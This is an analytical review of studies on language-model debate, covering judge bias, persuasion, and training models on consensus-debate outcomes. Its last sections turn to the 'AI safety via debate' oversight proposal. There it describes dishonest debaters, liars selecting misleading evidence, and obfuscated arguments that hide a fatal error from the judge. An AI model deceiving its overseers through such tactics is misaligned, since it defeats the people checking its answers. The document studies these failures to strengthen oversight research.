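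The fourth criterion was which argument attacked the opponent less. GPT-5-chat chose the argument against the model's own answer in 46.4% of cases, so the models attacked slightly more when they defended a side they did not favour.

### Why favoured sides win and unfavoured sides rate better

Carro and colleagues take the wins as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. I am cautious about that reading because the judge probably already agreed with the debaters.

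The four models seem to have agreed on most questions, since Carro and colleagues could group the questions by the moral rule that the models put first. If all the debaters answer that a bribe should be refused, the one defending its own answer always argues for refusal, and it may win only because the judge is also against bribery.

The verdicts fit this explanation. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever models were arguing. In 24 coin tosses, the more frequent side would come up about 58% of the time on average. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's own views played a substantial role. One side of these questions may also be easier to defend, and we can't distinguish between these two explanations from the verdicts.

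In the consultancy sessions, a consultant defending its own answer won more often whether it chose that side or was assigned it, so free choice was not the cause. These sessions had no opponent, so weak rebuttals cannot fully explain the advantage.

To explain why models got better ratings when arguing against their own beliefs, Carro and colleagues point to research on people, which finds that lying takes effort and that liars often tell longer, more elaborate stories. They doubt that this carries over to language models, and the limit of about 200 words left little room for longer stories anyway. A simpler explanation is that a harder case needs more work. In a debate about a bribe, the debater against it can point to the law, while the debater for it has to find reasons and examples. That extra work may improve the ratings without being enough to win the debate.

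Questions on which two models favour different sides would help to test this. Both models can argue for the same position, though only one favours it, and comparing their arguments cancels out the difficulty of the position and the judge's opinion of it.

A developer who filtered training data by verdict, keeping only the winning speeches, would mostly keep the positions the judge favored and might discard the better-written arguments. Arnesen and colleagues' preference pairs avoid this because both speeches in a pair defend the same side.

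### The advantage of speaking second

In a sequential debate with three rounds, the second debater can answer three speeches and the first debater only two, because nobody can answer the last speech. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, so an even-handed judge would give the second debater about 145 wins. The second debater won far more than that for every pair except o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

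Some of the second debater's advantage may come from its side rather than from the speaking order. The opening model chose its side after reading about the persona, and it often picked the side it did not favour. The second debater was then left with the side that the models, and probably the real judge, preferred. Reversing who opened would not remove this problem, because the persona could influence the new opener's choice in the same way. Repeating each debate with the same sides in the opposite order would separate the effect of side from the effect of order.

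Even so, the extra reply and the unanswered last speech are built into the format, and they affect transcripts used as training data. A model trained to imitate winners may learn from speeches that won because of their place in the order. The first debater's opening contains no rebuttal, so a dataset in which the same side always speaks first would contain more rebuttal from the other side. False claims in the last speech also go into the data unchallenged.

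Simultaneous speeches remove most of the imbalance, though both closing speeches then go unanswered. In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a compromise in which both sides write their openings without seeing the other's, then the supporting side speaks first in the rebuttals and second in the closing round. This divides the early advantage between the sides, but the supporting side still always has the last word.

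DEBATunE is less exposed because it trains only on statements written after the debate ends. A critic that speaks last has a similar advantage, which matters more once the verdict becomes a training reward.

Adding rounds of debate does not necessarily help the judge. In *MADRAG* (2026), an advocate and a sceptic argue over an essay before a judge model scores it. A second round sharply reduced the agreement between the judge's scores and the reference scores. When the judge read only the sceptic's speeches, agreement was close to zero.

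### Stable answers can still give way

Carro and colleagues count an answer as a belief if it survives rewording. *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025) uses a harder test. Two copies of a model debate a statement over four turns, and a third copy rates its agreement with the statement from −10 to 10 before and after reading the debate. The statements come from the Political Compass, a political questionnaire, plus some misinformation and nonsense, such as the claim that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles. In a second version, the copy defending the model's original opinion is told to argue badly.

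| Model | Average shift after rewording | After a fair debate | After a debate with a weak defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1.09 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| Llama 70B | 0.28 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Llama 7B | 0.34 | 8.82 | 8.91 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Llama 7B would easily pass a rewording test, but a single debate moved it by almost nine points. Making the defender argue badly hardly changed that shift, so the quality of the defence cannot have had much effect on Llama 7B. The weaker defence did change the result for Mistral Large. Qwen2 moved less after a debate than after a rewording.

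The size of a shift measures persuasion, and Rennard and colleagues did not rate the arguments themselves. They also did not have the models read a single essay instead of a debate, so it is unclear whether the exchange persuaded the models or whether any long argument would have. In the published prompts, the side that agrees with the statement speaks last in every debate, which may push the ratings upwards.

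Twenty people took the same test on 16 of the questions. They kept their views on religion, race and the economy but changed them on misinformation and nonsense. None of them changed their rating on abortion.

Newer models seem to hold their positions better, at least when they take part in the discussion. In Qian's experiment, models that began with their own opinions on 50 questions kept the same answer in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. They supported their reasons less firmly. After an objection, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its own earlier position fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. Qian did not test whether the debates improved the answers.

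### Shallow, poorly grounded and wordy speeches

Li, Wang and colleagues call the speeches that models write in competitive debates "fluent yet shallow". Their system, R-Debater, retrieves material from 1,000 Chinese tournament debates, lists the flaws in the opponent's reasoning, and revises each speech until an internal reviewer accepts it. They compared it with a single prompt to the same model, with simple retrieval, and with the multi-agent system that Zhang and colleagues built.

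With GPT-4o, the single prompt scored 0.940 out of 1 for logic but only 0.226 for factual support. Simple retrieval raised factual support to 0.609, and R-Debater raised it to 0.627. The overall score was 0.641 with the single prompt, 0.770 with simple retrieval and 0.822 with R-Debater, so simple retrieval accounted for about 70% of R-Debater's gain. The single prompt's main weakness was therefore a lack of evidence, which an opponent without access to sources would do little to fix.

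The 20 experienced debaters who rated the speeches also chose their favourite. They picked R-Debater in 76.3% of cases, Zhang and colleagues' system in 15.8%, the single prompt in 7.9% and simple retrieval never. These percentages are consistent with 38 choices in total, so the sample may have been small. Simple retrieval had scored well above the single prompt on the automatic measure, but the debaters disagreed. All four methods continued the same debates, so this experiment tests planning, retrieval and revision rather than the benefit of debating. R-Debater also used more computation than the single prompt.

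*SAD* contains 392,822 forum dialogues from ChangeMyView, labelled with five strategies: question, causality, example, analogy and statement. Five graduate students with debating experience rated models' replies from 1 to 3. Qwen3-8B scored 1.46 for persuasiveness before training, 1.83 after DPO, and 2.24 when the prompt also named the strategies to use.

GPT-4.1 rated Qwen3-8B almost no more persuasive after the same training. The score fell from 3.85 to 3.04 after supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to copy forum replies, and rose to 3.88 after preference training with DPO. GPT-4.1 may give higher scores to text that reads as if a model wrote it. Every reply in the comparison came from a single call, and none was compared with a version produced through debate.

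In the 2025 Touché competition, systems argued in short replies against simulated users for up to five turns, drawing on a collection of about 300,000 arguments (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Touché 2025*). The baseline returned the best-matching counterclaim verbatim. Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar (2025, *DS@GT at Touché*) entered six large models with a single prompt each and a limit of 60 words. They found the models' replies wordy, averaging 44 to 57 words in trial debates, against 23 for the baseline.

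| System | Average words | Right number of arguments | Supported by the retrieved text | Relevant and opposed | Clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.1 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 51.5 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 56.5 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Baseline | 23.4 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

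The models stayed close to their length limit, so "wordy" mostly means longer than a copied claim. Length doesn't explain the scores, since GPT-4.1 wrote slightly more than GPT-4o but did far better on the number-of-arguments measure, which allows at most one attack and one defence per reply.

The more serious problem is that the retrieved text often didn't support the replies. The scores in the table come from automatic evaluators, which were poor at judging this. Human experts read a sample of 20 debates and found such support in only 24% of replies, though 78% were relevant and took the opposing side. Touché has no comparison between debated and undebated arguments. Extra steps may help, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that planned, searched and selected arguments before writing beat four of the six large models.

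### The comparison that is still missing

No published study seems to have used human raters to compare arguments produced through debate with single-pass or self-revised arguments produced with the same amount of computation. Existing studies collected human ratings to address other questions.

| Study | What people compared or rated | Equal computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | R-Debater, another multi-agent system, simple retrieval and a single prompt | No |
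| Zhang and colleagues | A multi-agent system, a simpler system and human debaters | No |
| *SAD* | Single replies, before and after training, with and without named strategies | Roughly |
| Rennard and colleagues | Their own opinions before and after a debate | No solo version |

Three experienced debate judges helped rank Zhang and colleagues' system at about human level. In that system, a writer drafts each speech and a reviewer on the same side requests changes. R-Debater uses a similar loop. Both systems therefore combine debate with self-revision, and without a comparison that separates the two, their success could come from either.

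Studies that do control for computation mostly measure outcomes that reveal little about which argument a reader would find better. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), models that corrected their own answers in isolation did better than models in a consensus debate, and used fewer tokens. On hard general-knowledge questions, Qwen reached 66.7% accuracy alone with 6,170 tokens and 60.7% in debate with 17,401. *RedDebate* found that debate did better than self-correction in isolation on the safety of responses.

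The experiment would not be difficult. It could use the controls suggested for DEBATunE, which are self-revision and merging several drafts into one. Every method should get the same number of tokens, and readers should not know which method produced each text. Half of the statements should defend a side the model does not favour, because an opponent may help most when the model's preference conflicts with its task.

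## Training on debates that end in agreement

Experiments on consensus debate can measure directly whether training on a debate makes a model more accurate, because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, while somebody has to rate an essay. They also show how much an exchange can achieve when no model has to defend an assigned side. Agreement was not useful for DEBATunE, which needed a firm statement for each position. Most of the experiments below use agreement as the training signal, treating the answer that most models settle on as correct.

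### A vote in place of an answer key

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 500 problems, without the answers, to three copies of one model. The copies held a consensus debate on each problem, reading summaries of each other's solutions, and their final vote served as the answer key.

The debates then supplied separate training sets for two kinds of model. A generator writes a first solution, and a critic writes a revised one after reading the others. Each generator learned from one copy's own first solutions, and only from those that matched the vote. Each critic learned from one copy's whole series of solutions, provided that the last one matched the vote. The critic's training set was the mixture

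w D⁻ + (1 − w) D⁺

D⁻ contains the series that began with a different answer and ended with the majority's, and D⁺ contains the series that began and ended with the majority's answer. The weight w sets the share of corrected answers. If corrections are rare, a critic without this weighting would be trained mostly on examples that leave the solution unchanged.

Suppose the three copies first answer 12, 15 and 12, and all answer 12 after the exchange. The first copy's opening solution becomes training data for its generator. The second copy's opening solution is not used to train its generator, but its change from 15 to 12 becomes training data for its critic, as an example of a correction. If all three had ended on 15 instead, the same rules would have trained the models to treat 15 as correct.

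After training, the three generators open each debate, the three critics continue it, and a vote again decides the answer. The table shows accuracy after one round of training on MATH, a set of competition problems. Subramaniam and colleagues used the three easiest of its five difficulty levels.

| Model | Untrained, alone | Trained on debates, alone | Untrained, in debate | One trained model, in debate | Separate generators and critics, in debate |
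| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3 4B | 45.6 | 50.2 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6 | 17.2 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 46.8 | 48.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 60.6 |

Phi-3 improved by 13.2 points, but 7.8 of those came from debating without any training. When the trained models answered alone, Phi-3 gained 4.6 points and the others gained between 0.6 and 2.1. Most of these scores have a standard error of about two points. So the method mainly improved the group's answers and did much less for the accuracy of a model answering alone, which is what a developer wants when using a single call.

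Subramaniam and colleagues also trained models on majority votes taken without a debate. With Phi-3, three such models voting together reached 48.6%, ten points below the full method. This control changes both the training data and the way the models answer, since they voted instead of debating.

### Why a single model stalls

The advantage of using separate models grows when the cycle of debate and training repeats. Phi-3 rose from 58.8% after the first round of training to 66.0% after the fifth, and Mistral rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. A single model trained on its own debate outputs stopped improving after one round and then got worse.

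Subramaniam and colleagues attribute the stall to a loss of diversity. The solutions that win the vote tend to be similar in style and method, and a model trained on them produces similar ones. The next debate then has fewer alternatives to compare and fewer chances for one copy to catch another's errors. They measure diversity partly by the share of models whose final answer differs from the majority's. This share also falls when all the models become more accurate, but that can't explain the stall, since the single model's accuracy was falling too. Measures that compare the solutions' texts showed the same contrast between one model and several.

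More random sampling did not fix the problem, and neither did telling copies of one model their roles. With role labels, LLaMA-3 reached 50.8%, about the same as in an ordinary debate and well below the separately trained models' 57.4%.

A small mathematical model illustrates how separate training might preserve diversity. It gives each language model a skill S on each of three topics, with the three skills adding up to 1. A model trains on the problems it already solves, so each skill grows in proportion to its current size:

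S_new ∝ S (1 + S)

The three skills are then rescaled to add up to 1 again. A model with skills of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 moves to about 0.418, 0.291 and 0.291, and the gap keeps widening. Each model drifts towards one topic, and models that start with different small advantages drift towards different topics.

This explains the diversity but not the accuracy. If each of three models specialises in a different topic, the other two can outvote the specialist on its own topic unless the critics recognise the better solution. The experiment also compared six sets of trained parameters with one, so some of the advantage may come from having more parameters. Running six models is expensive, which Subramaniam and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

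### Imitation, rewards and preferences

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, by Samanta and colleagues at Meta, is the most direct test of how to use a finished debate. Three copies of a model debated 1,500 problems from each of three mathematics datasets. Samanta and colleagues sorted the final solutions by whether they agreed with the majority, then trained models on them in four ways. They call the framework MACA.

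- Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the majority's solutions.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, had the model write several new solutions to each problem and rewarded those whose answer matched the debate's consensus.
- DPO used pairs, with a majority solution as the better response and a minority solution as the worse one.
- KTO, a related method, also learned from both groups but did not need to pair them.

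GRPO compares each solution with the rest of its group. In the common version, the strength of the training signal is

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If six of eight solutions match the consensus and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each of the six gets a mild upward push of 0.58, and each of the other two gets a strong downward push of 1.73. If all eight agree, none of them gets a push in either direction.

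Averaged over four models and three datasets, accuracy for a model answering alone came out as follows.

| Training | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 32.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.8 |
| GRPO with a consensus reward | 38.6 |
| KTO | 44.2 |
| DPO | 46.6 |

DPO was best in seven of the twelve cases and KTO in three. GRPO was best for Phi 4B on two datasets, on one of them by more than eleven points.

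The labels were often wrong. In a sample of 2,226 solutions, 68.0% of those in the majority were correct, as were 28.1% of those in the minority. Even so, replacing the vote with the true answers brought no consistent benefit. With DPO, Llama 8B reached 46.4% on MATH using debate labels and 45.1% using true ones. Comparisons can work with labels this noisy partly because the preferred solution only has to be better than the rejected one on average.

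A limit of 256 tokens per answer complicates these results. Under that limit, training raised Qwen 2B's accuracy on MATH from 11.6% to 26.8%. Without it, the same training raised accuracy from 38.9% to 45.2%, so removing the limit helped the untrained model more than training did. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, most of the gain remained without the limit, with accuracy rising from 48.9% to 71.3%.

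Samanta and colleagues attribute between 69% and 100% of the improvements to better reasoning rather than to finishing within the token limit. Their figure for Qwen 2B on MATH is 100%, which is hard to accept because doubling the limit to 512 tokens in their own tests raised the untrained model's accuracy from 10.4% to 32.8%. The limit may also have favoured DPO and KTO. A solution cut off before its answer can't match the majority, so it becomes a rejected example. Models trained with these two methods therefore probably learned to avoid rambling, whereas supervised fine-tuning used no rejected examples.

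### A conflicting result

In *Debate, Train, Evolve* (2025), Srivastava, Bi and colleagues also trained a single model on the results of consensus debates, but found that GRPO worked best. They tested on GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K's problems to make them harder to solve by following familiar patterns.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.0 | 47.3 | 51.3 | 55.9 |
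| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.8 | 58.3 | 64.3 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 74.7 |

Samanta and colleagues rewarded only a match with the consensus, while Srivastava and colleagues gave 2 points for a match, up to 0.5 for following the required format, and up to 0.5 for brevity. If part of DPO's advantage in the first experiment came from learning to finish on time, a reward for brevity would have given GRPO the same help. This is a guess, since the models and datasets differed too.

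Both groups found supervised fine-tuning to be the weakest training method, and sometimes harmful. DEBATunE used it successfully, but to train a small model on output from the stronger GPT-3.5. A model fine-tuned on its own majority solutions is trained on little that it could not already write.

Srivastava and colleagues' method raised accuracy on GSM-Plus by an average of 8.9 points across six models. The trained model, answering alone, beat a debate among three untrained copies by 2.4 points. This is a much better result for proposer accuracy than Subramaniam and colleagues obtained, and everyday use no longer requires the extra computation of a debate.

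The size of the gain is less certain. For four of the six models, the headline score equals the best test result among six training settings, which suggests that the researchers chose the setting after seeing the test scores. For the other two models, the headline score is higher than the result from any of the six settings. Qwen 14B, for instance, has a headline score of 78.9%, but its best result among the six is 75.9%. Some settings failed completely. At the same sampling temperature, Llama 8B scored 86.8% on GSM8K after 2,000 training steps and 0.15% after 10,000.

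A second cycle of debate and training added almost nothing, as with the single model in *Multiagent Finetuning*, and Qwen 1.5B lost 2.8 points on GSM-Plus. Srivastava and colleagues link the loss to how far the model drifts from its earlier version, and making sampling less random reduced both the drift and the loss. MACA's gains also came almost entirely from the first cycle. Llama 8B's accuracy on MATH when answering alone rose from 22.9% to 44.5% in that cycle, then to 44.7% and 44.9% in the next two.

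### How much the exchange adds to the label

*Debate, Train, Evolve* describes its method as learning from debate traces, the reasoning that the models exchanged. But the reward depends only on the final answer, the format and the length. The model writes its own solutions during training and never has to reproduce or respond to anything from the debate. Debate therefore serves mainly to label problems, which a vote without any exchange could also do.

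Training only on problems where the models initially disagreed produced scores 4.4 points lower, on average, than training on all the problems. Problems that needed no debate were evidently useful too. However, the full set was larger, so this result does not show that disagreement itself was unhelpful.

Samanta and colleagues tested more directly whether the exchange helps. They compared DPO on labels from a vote over the opening answers with DPO on labels from the full debate. Across four models and two datasets, the vote labels improved accuracy by an average of 5.7 points and the debate labels by 13.3. The debate labels did better in all eight combinations. This is the best evidence that an exchange can improve training data for questions with a right answer.

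Two other explanations remain possible. The debate used six solutions per problem, three opening answers and three revisions, while the vote used only three. A vote over six independent answers would have used less compute than the debate and might have produced better labels than a vote over three. The debate version also put the other models' solutions into the training prompts, so it changed the task as well as the label.

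The choice of training method mattered about as much as the exchange of arguments. GRPO with labels from the opening vote raised Qwen 2B's GSM8K score by 24.5 points, slightly more than DPO with debate labels did. The same GRPO procedure lowered Llama 3B's score by 22.3 points.

### Training a model to revise its answers

A consensus label can't correct an error that most of the models make. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, avoid this by checking every solution against the true answer. In their method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, a model writes eight solutions to a problem. The program picks two and shows them to the model, one as an earlier reply and the other as another agent's objection. In the better version of the method, these two solutions give the two most common answers. The model must then say where they conflict, find the mistake and give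 a final answer. It learns from both the first solutions and the later ones, each of which earns +1 if correct and −1 if not.

The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, without the second stage. Five copies then solved problems from four mathematics tests, first by voting on their initial answers and then after one round of debate.

| Model and training | Vote | After debate | Change |
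| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary | 32.8 | 33.6 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, self-debate | 34.1 | 35.8 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary | 52.8 | 52.9 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, self-debate | 54.2 | 57.7 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, self-debate | 56.7 | 61.6 | +4.9 |

With ordinary training, debate hardly helped. After self-debate training, the 4B model corrected a wrong answer in 9.4% of cases, up from 5.3%, and abandoned a right one in 2.2%, down from 3.3%.

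The models also improved when answering alone, by 1.3 to 3.6 points. Self-debate involves extra training, which could explain the gain. To check, Liu and colleagues cut self-debate training for the 4B model from 200 steps to 125, so that it used less computation than ordinary training. Accuracy after debate was still higher than with ordinary training, at 55.8% against 52.9%, but accuracy from a vote over the opening answers was a point lower. The skill at revising therefore seems real, but the improvement in first answers may depend on the longer training.

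Liu and colleagues explain the effect with a model of belief that they take from Choi and colleagues. Let p be the weight an agent gives to the right answer. If its peers are on average as likely to be right as it is, then reading their answers leaves p unchanged on average. The group may converge on the truth or on an error, and these possibilities balance out. Adding the agent's own criticism gives

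expected new p = old p + δ / (A + C)

where δ is the extra weight that this criticism gives to the right answer, A is the evidence the agent has already accumulated, and C is the evidence added in the round. Agreement alone contributes nothing here. Debate helps only if δ is positive, meaning that the agents can tell good reasoning from bad. Since A grows every round, the same skill also counts for less each time, which fits the early peak that Liu and colleagues saw on three of the four tests.

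### Voting with as many answers

The gains in the table above come from an unequal comparison, since the vote used five answers and the debate used ten. Choi and colleagues, and Ferreira and colleagues, had already shown that votes often match or beat debates that use more compute.

Liu and colleagues did not test a vote over ten answers, but they also ran groups of three and seven. A debate among three models uses six answers, so it can be compared with votes over five and seven answers.

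| Model and training | Vote over 5 answers | Debate with 6 answers | Vote over 7 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary | 52.8 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, self-debate | 54.2 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, self-debate | 34.1 | 35.1 | 35.3 |

Debate loses most of its advantage over voting when both use nearly the same number of answers. The 4B model trained on self-debate scored 54.4% in debate and 54.2% in a vote with one fewer answer. With ordinary training, the vote scored clearly higher. The scores for votes over seven answers are probably too low, because Liu and colleagues shortened the answers on three of the tests to fit seven models' solutions into one debate. Reading the earlier solutions also added to the computation the debates required.

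There is no such close comparison for the 8B model, which gained most from debating. In a separate evaluation, a vote over 32 answers per problem (four on the largest test) reached 65.0%, compared with 61.6% for the debate with ten answers. A vote over ten answers might score higher or lower than the debate.

Defenders of debate have two good replies. First, most of these comparisons use models not trained to debate, and self-debate training improved the result of a six-answer debate by 3.9 points with the 4B model. Second, the debates are needed only during training. If they produce better labels, as MACA's results suggest, the trained model can answer alone afterwards, and the compute a debate uses per question no longer matters. Testing the second reply requires a comparison with a model trained on votes that used as much compute as the debates, and none of the four training experiments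 reports one.

### Errors that copies share

Voting and debate both work best when the models make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues express this as an effective number of voters,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of models and ρ measures how closely their answers move together, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. With ρ at 0.5, five models count as 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them would count as more than two. The formula comes from an upper bound on the error rate of a vote, so it is a rough guide. It does help explain why a vote before any discussion is hard to beat. Once the models have read the same solutions, their answers become more alike, and a vote among them carries less information.

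Training on the majority answer can reinforce a mistake, as an example from MACA shows. A car has used 4 gallons over 100 miles, and its tank holds 12 gallons. Two copies of the untrained model concluded that a full tank would last 48 miles, while the third correctly answered 300. After the discussion, the majority answer was still 48. Under MACA's rules, a solution ending in 48 becomes the preferred response and the one ending in 300 becomes the rejected response. Training on many problems can outweigh such cases only if the majority is right often enough on the others. The trained copies did solve this problem.

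Longer explanations can make a shared error more persuasive. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which five copies of the self-debate 4B model discussed a problem from MATH500, one of their four tests, for two rounds. The correct solutions were much shorter than the wrong ones, and more copies moved to the wrong answer as the debate went on. This is only one case, but across all of MATH500, a round of debate lowered that model's accuracy from 87.0% to 85.9%. Srivastava and colleagues also found that models tended to adopt longer explanations whether or not the logic was valid.

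Liu and colleagues' training would still penalize a long wrong answer because it checks whether the result is correct, but a consensus label would reward that answer if the debaters agreed on it. MACA's models wrote answers 22% to 36% shorter after training, but they had learned from debates in which no model could write more than 256 tokens.

Using different models is one way to reduce shared errors. In two-model debates on GSM8K with the same sampling settings, a pair of Qwen 1.5B models reached 71.6%, a pair of Llama 3B models 72.4%, and one of each 76.6%. All three pairings had two models, so the mixed pair's advantage is unlikely to come from extra answers. But the partners have to be about equally good. Qwen 1.5B scored 62.8% alone and only 58.9% with a 0.5B partner. This result contradicts Srivastava and colleagues' conclusion that a weaker partner does no serious harm.

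### Criticism without assigned sides

In consensus debate, each model is free to agree or disagree, and small models often give in. Srivastava and colleagues measured how often a model switched to an answer that a peer had just given. They then changed the prompt to require each model to look for errors in all the solutions, including its own, and either defend its answer or explain why it changed. On GSM-Plus, this cut the rate of giving in from 0.28 to 0.13 and raised the accuracy of three-model debates by an average of 3.7 points over the usual prompt.

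Subramaniam and colleagues tested a version in which GPT-3.5 had to combine its solution with the others instead of criticising them. Accuracy on MATH was 53.6% before training and 56.4% after, compared with 55.7% and 60.6% for the version with criticism. The difference between the versions before training is within the margin of error, and the difference after training is not much larger than that margin, but both favour criticism.

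Neither experiment went as far as assigning sides. If the fuel problem had been an adversarial debate between 48 and 300, the correct and wrong answers would each have had a committed defender and half of the transcript, regardless of how many copies believed each one. A vote between two debaters who aren't allowed to change sides always ends in a tie, so the result would depend on whether a judge could follow the division of 100 by 4.

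## The proposal to align AI by debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two agents to argue against each other, using a judge's verdict as the training signal. They wanted a way to reward an AI system for good answers to questions that no person can answer or even check unaided. People can train a robot to do a backflip that they could not program themselves, because they know a good backflip when they see one. They can't judge a mathematical proof thousands of pages long just by looking at it. In a debate, each agent looks for flaws in what the other says, so a person only has to judge the argument.

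### The game

Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum. The agents learn by self-play, so each faces a harder opponent as the other improves.

The purpose of the debate is to produce a reward for training. Training needs only the judge's verdict, whereas DEBATunE had no judge and kept the final statement. After training, an agent can give the user its opening answer without a debate. People could not judge every training debate, so Irving and colleagues expected another model to learn to predict human verdicts and do most of the judging.

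In the proposal, the agents choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one, because Irving and colleagues did not want to reward an agent for convincing the judge of a falsehood it was assigned. Most experiments, including theirs, assign sides anyway, on the reasoning that if an honest debater beats every liar, an agent free to choose will do best by being honest.

### Why honesty should win

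Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The argument for it has four premises.

1. A false answer depends on at least one false claim.
2. The opponent can find that claim, and gains by attacking it.
3. Each reply narrows the dispute, until it turns on a point simple enough for the judge to check.
4. The judge gets that point right.

If all four hold, a liar loses to a good opponent, so the best strategy is to be honest. Training may still not find that strategy.

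In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which the judge had not considered. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The published exchange ends there, but the next turn would depend on when the holiday starts. If it starts in ten days, Alice can win by saying so, since the judge can check a calendar. If it starts in a month, she has no reply and Bob wins.

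The debate never mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers because it follows only one path through the full case for an answer, which is a tree of every possible point and reply. That path is informative only if both agents choose their best move each time, just as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening was better. For the same reason, debaters can't change their answers halfway. If Alice responded to the suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should lose, because she would have left Bob's objection to Alaska unanswered.

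A debater can win with one successful attack, however many good points the other side has made. This rule suits chains of reasoning better than conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. For such conclusions, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has claimed too much confidence in it.

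### What the complexity result says

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. It can handle the class NP if one agent supplies a solution for it to check, and PSPACE if two agents debate, with more turns allowed for longer questions. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including any that would take exponential time to solve directly.

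Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and she claims 15 up to 50 and 11 above. Bob replies that her count for the upper half is wrong. Alice then splits that half the same way, and after at most seven splits in total, the dispute is about a single number, perhaps 91, which Alice has counted as prime. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up at each split and then divide 91 by 7 to see that it is not prime. For a range up to a million, 20 splits are enough.

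Bob has to know which half is wrong every time, which in general means doing the count himself. He can do this in the theorem because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. It shows that debate can settle questions the judge could not answer alone, but not that people judge as reliably as an algorithm or that real models can debate this well.

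### The image experiment

The paper's one experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six of an image's non-black pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel at a time. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The table gives the percentage of images on which the right digit won.

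| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

With four pixels, 25.5 of the 37 points gained came from making the liar commit to one false digit. Once the liar has claimed that a 5 is a 6, the honest debater can reveal the pixels that rule out a 6. Without the commitment, the honest debater has to rule out all nine false digits at once. The liar could still choose to commit to whichever false digit worked best.

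Moving second helped here too. With six pixels and a liar that had committed to an answer, the honest debater won 90.4% of debates when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Without the commitment, the gap between moving second and moving first was 14 percentage points.

The pixel experiment tested the game but not training, because no debater learned anything. A search program with full access to the judge chose each pixel after simulating 10,000 continuations. Every pixel was genuine, so a liar could select misleading evidence but not invent it. OpenAI's announcement *AI safety via debate* (2018) describes informal games in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and could lie freely in what they said. The honest player tended to win. The players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar time to invent consistent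 details.

### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tried the 2018 rules with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems, such as evasive answers and words that changed meaning during a debate, but one remained. In *Debate update*, they reported that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find, which they call an obfuscated argument. Debate assumes that the opponent can find the false step, and that assumption fails here, even though the judge could check the step if someone pointed to it.

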